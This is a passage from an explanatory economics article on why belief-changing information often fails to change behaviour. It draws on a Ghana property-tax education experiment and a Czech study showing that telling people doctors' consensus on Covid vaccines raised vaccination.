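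If the worker's other values stayed the same, a message that faded as much as the statistic would raise enrolment by 40 × 0.25 × 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.5 points, and one that faded as much as the story would raise it by 1.4 points. However, the products were imaginary, so participants had no reason to remember them. When people learned about past house prices in their own area, about 70% of the initial change in their beliefs remained after two months.

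The difference between informed and uninformed groups can also shrink without anyone forgetting. Suppose the informed workers first say 40% and the control group 30%, and two months later the difference has fallen from 10 points to 6. The informed group may have slipped back to 36%, or the control group may have read the news and moved up to 34%. In the first case, a reminder would help, as quarterly messages to Italian firms kept their expectations different from those of uninformed firms. In the second, the informed group kept its new belief, and the experiment had only given it the information earlier. A single percentage for the remaining difference doesn't show which of these happened.

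Fading beliefs also matter less when people need to act only once. After a student has enrolled or a homeowner has turned down an offer, the decision can stand even if they stop believing the figure.

### Knowledge that pulls both ways

People may remember what they learn and still not change their behaviour if the information gives them reasons both for and against acting. Coibion and Gorodnichenko review evidence that higher expected inflation and greater uncertainty about inflation have opposite effects on households' investments and job search. A message that changes both expectations and uncertainty could therefore leave behaviour unchanged.

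The same problem may have affected an experiment in Ghana. In *Tax Knowledge in Equilibrium* (2026), Anders Jensen (not the author of the Dominican study), Kumar and Poensgen studied property taxes in a district of Accra, where officials deliver bills and collect payments in person. They gave randomly chosen owners a short summary of how the tax works and invited them to a workshop on their rights and duties, led by an independent tax expert. About 23% attended. In a survey partway through the study, 92% of the households outside this programme could not name any feature of a property that determines its tax.

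The campaign increased knowledge among the owners it reached, and owners in the same areas who had received nothing learned from their neighbours. The total gain in knowledge was 1.6 times the direct gain. Comparing only neighbours would have missed much of this effect, so the researchers kept some areas entirely free of the campaign.

Tax payments did not change, and the researchers retitled the paper *Knowledge Without Taxation?* in a version released in November 2026. The null result does not rule out a change that would be large relative to the control group, where only 12% of owners paid at all. If the experiment's four arms were equal in size, a simple comparison of about 430 educated owners with 300 control owners would have a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way. The researchers describe their estimates as fairly precise, and their fuller analysis may narrow that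 range.

The experiment also randomised what the tax officials knew, which allowed a direct test of two explanations. One was that officials avoided owners who were likely to ask difficult questions, but officials who received a map of the areas with many educated owners did not visit those areas any less. The other was that the officials themselves knew too little, but giving them the same education as the owners did not raise payments either.

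The other explanations rely on owners' survey answers. Educated owners participated more actively in meetings with officials, but rated the officials no better than other owners did. They knew more legal ways to reduce their bill, but were no more likely to have used them. They also came to believe, correctly, that the local government was less able to enforce the tax than they had thought.

Learning how weak enforcement is gives people a reason not to pay. If it lowered the payment rate by 2 percentage points, and learning why the tax exists raised it by 2, the researchers would find no effect on payments even though both beliefs mattered. Jensen and his co-authors think the changes in beliefs about enforcement were probably too small to reduce payments on their own. The experiment could not separate the two effects, because every owner who received the education heard about both rights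 and duties.

### A correction that raised vaccination

In the Czech Republic, a single correction affected behaviour for months. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer, Cahlíková and Chytilová, 2022) draws on a survey of 9,650 Czech doctors, 90% of whom trusted the Covid vaccines. In a representative sample of 2,101 people, 90% underestimated that share, and the most common guess was 50%.

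In March 2021, when most Czech adults could not yet get a vaccine, the researchers told a randomly chosen part of the sample the true figure. They then repeatedly asked the whole sample over nine months whether they had been vaccinated. The vaccinated share was roughly 4 percentage points higher in the informed group, and the difference persisted.

Someone who had guessed 50% had a gap of 40 points, the same as the invented worker. An effect of 4 points means that the product of the other three factors was about 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the worker. The comparison is rough, because guesses varied and people with smaller gaps had less to learn.

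Several features may have helped. Doctors' trust in a vaccine is directly relevant to whether to take it, so people did not have to work out what the figure meant for them. Vaccination was free, took one or two appointments, and could not be undone if the belief later faded. Doctors may also be more persuasive on vaccines than economists are on trade. But Bartoš and colleagues randomised only the information, so their experiment can't show which features mattered. Participants reported their own vaccination status, but a wish to please the researchers seems unlikely to explain a difference that lasted across months of surveys.

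### What the researchers varied

The explanations differ in how directly researchers have tested them.

| Explanation for a weak response | Varied at random | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| People don't know what the belief implies | A conversation with an AI assistant | That advice, not time spent thinking, made the difference |
| Acting is complicated | Help with the college aid form | That the families without help had changed their beliefs |
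| People are unsure of the right choice | The difficulty of small problems | That the same doubt weakens major decisions |
| The belief matters little to the decision | Nothing | The whole explanation, from people's stated reasons |
| The change in belief fades | A story or a statistic | That slower fading would lead to more action |
| Officials avoid educated taxpayers | A map of where they lived | None needed, since officials' visits did not change |
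| New knowledge pulls both ways | Tax education as a whole | That the separate effects cancelled out |

Even the randomised experiments mostly test one step at a time between receiving information and acting on it. The memory experiment measured beliefs but no later decision, and the college experiment tracked decisions without establishing what families believed. Gorodnichenko and Heil came closest to testing the full sequence, because they varied beliefs and advice separately and measured how each affected spending.

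Explanations proposed after a null result need more caution, because researchers can compare many survey answers and some will fit by chance. In Ghana, the owners' lower opinion of enforcement is a plausible reason for the unchanged payments. To test it, the researchers would have to tell some owners only about their duties and others only about enforcement, then compare their payments.
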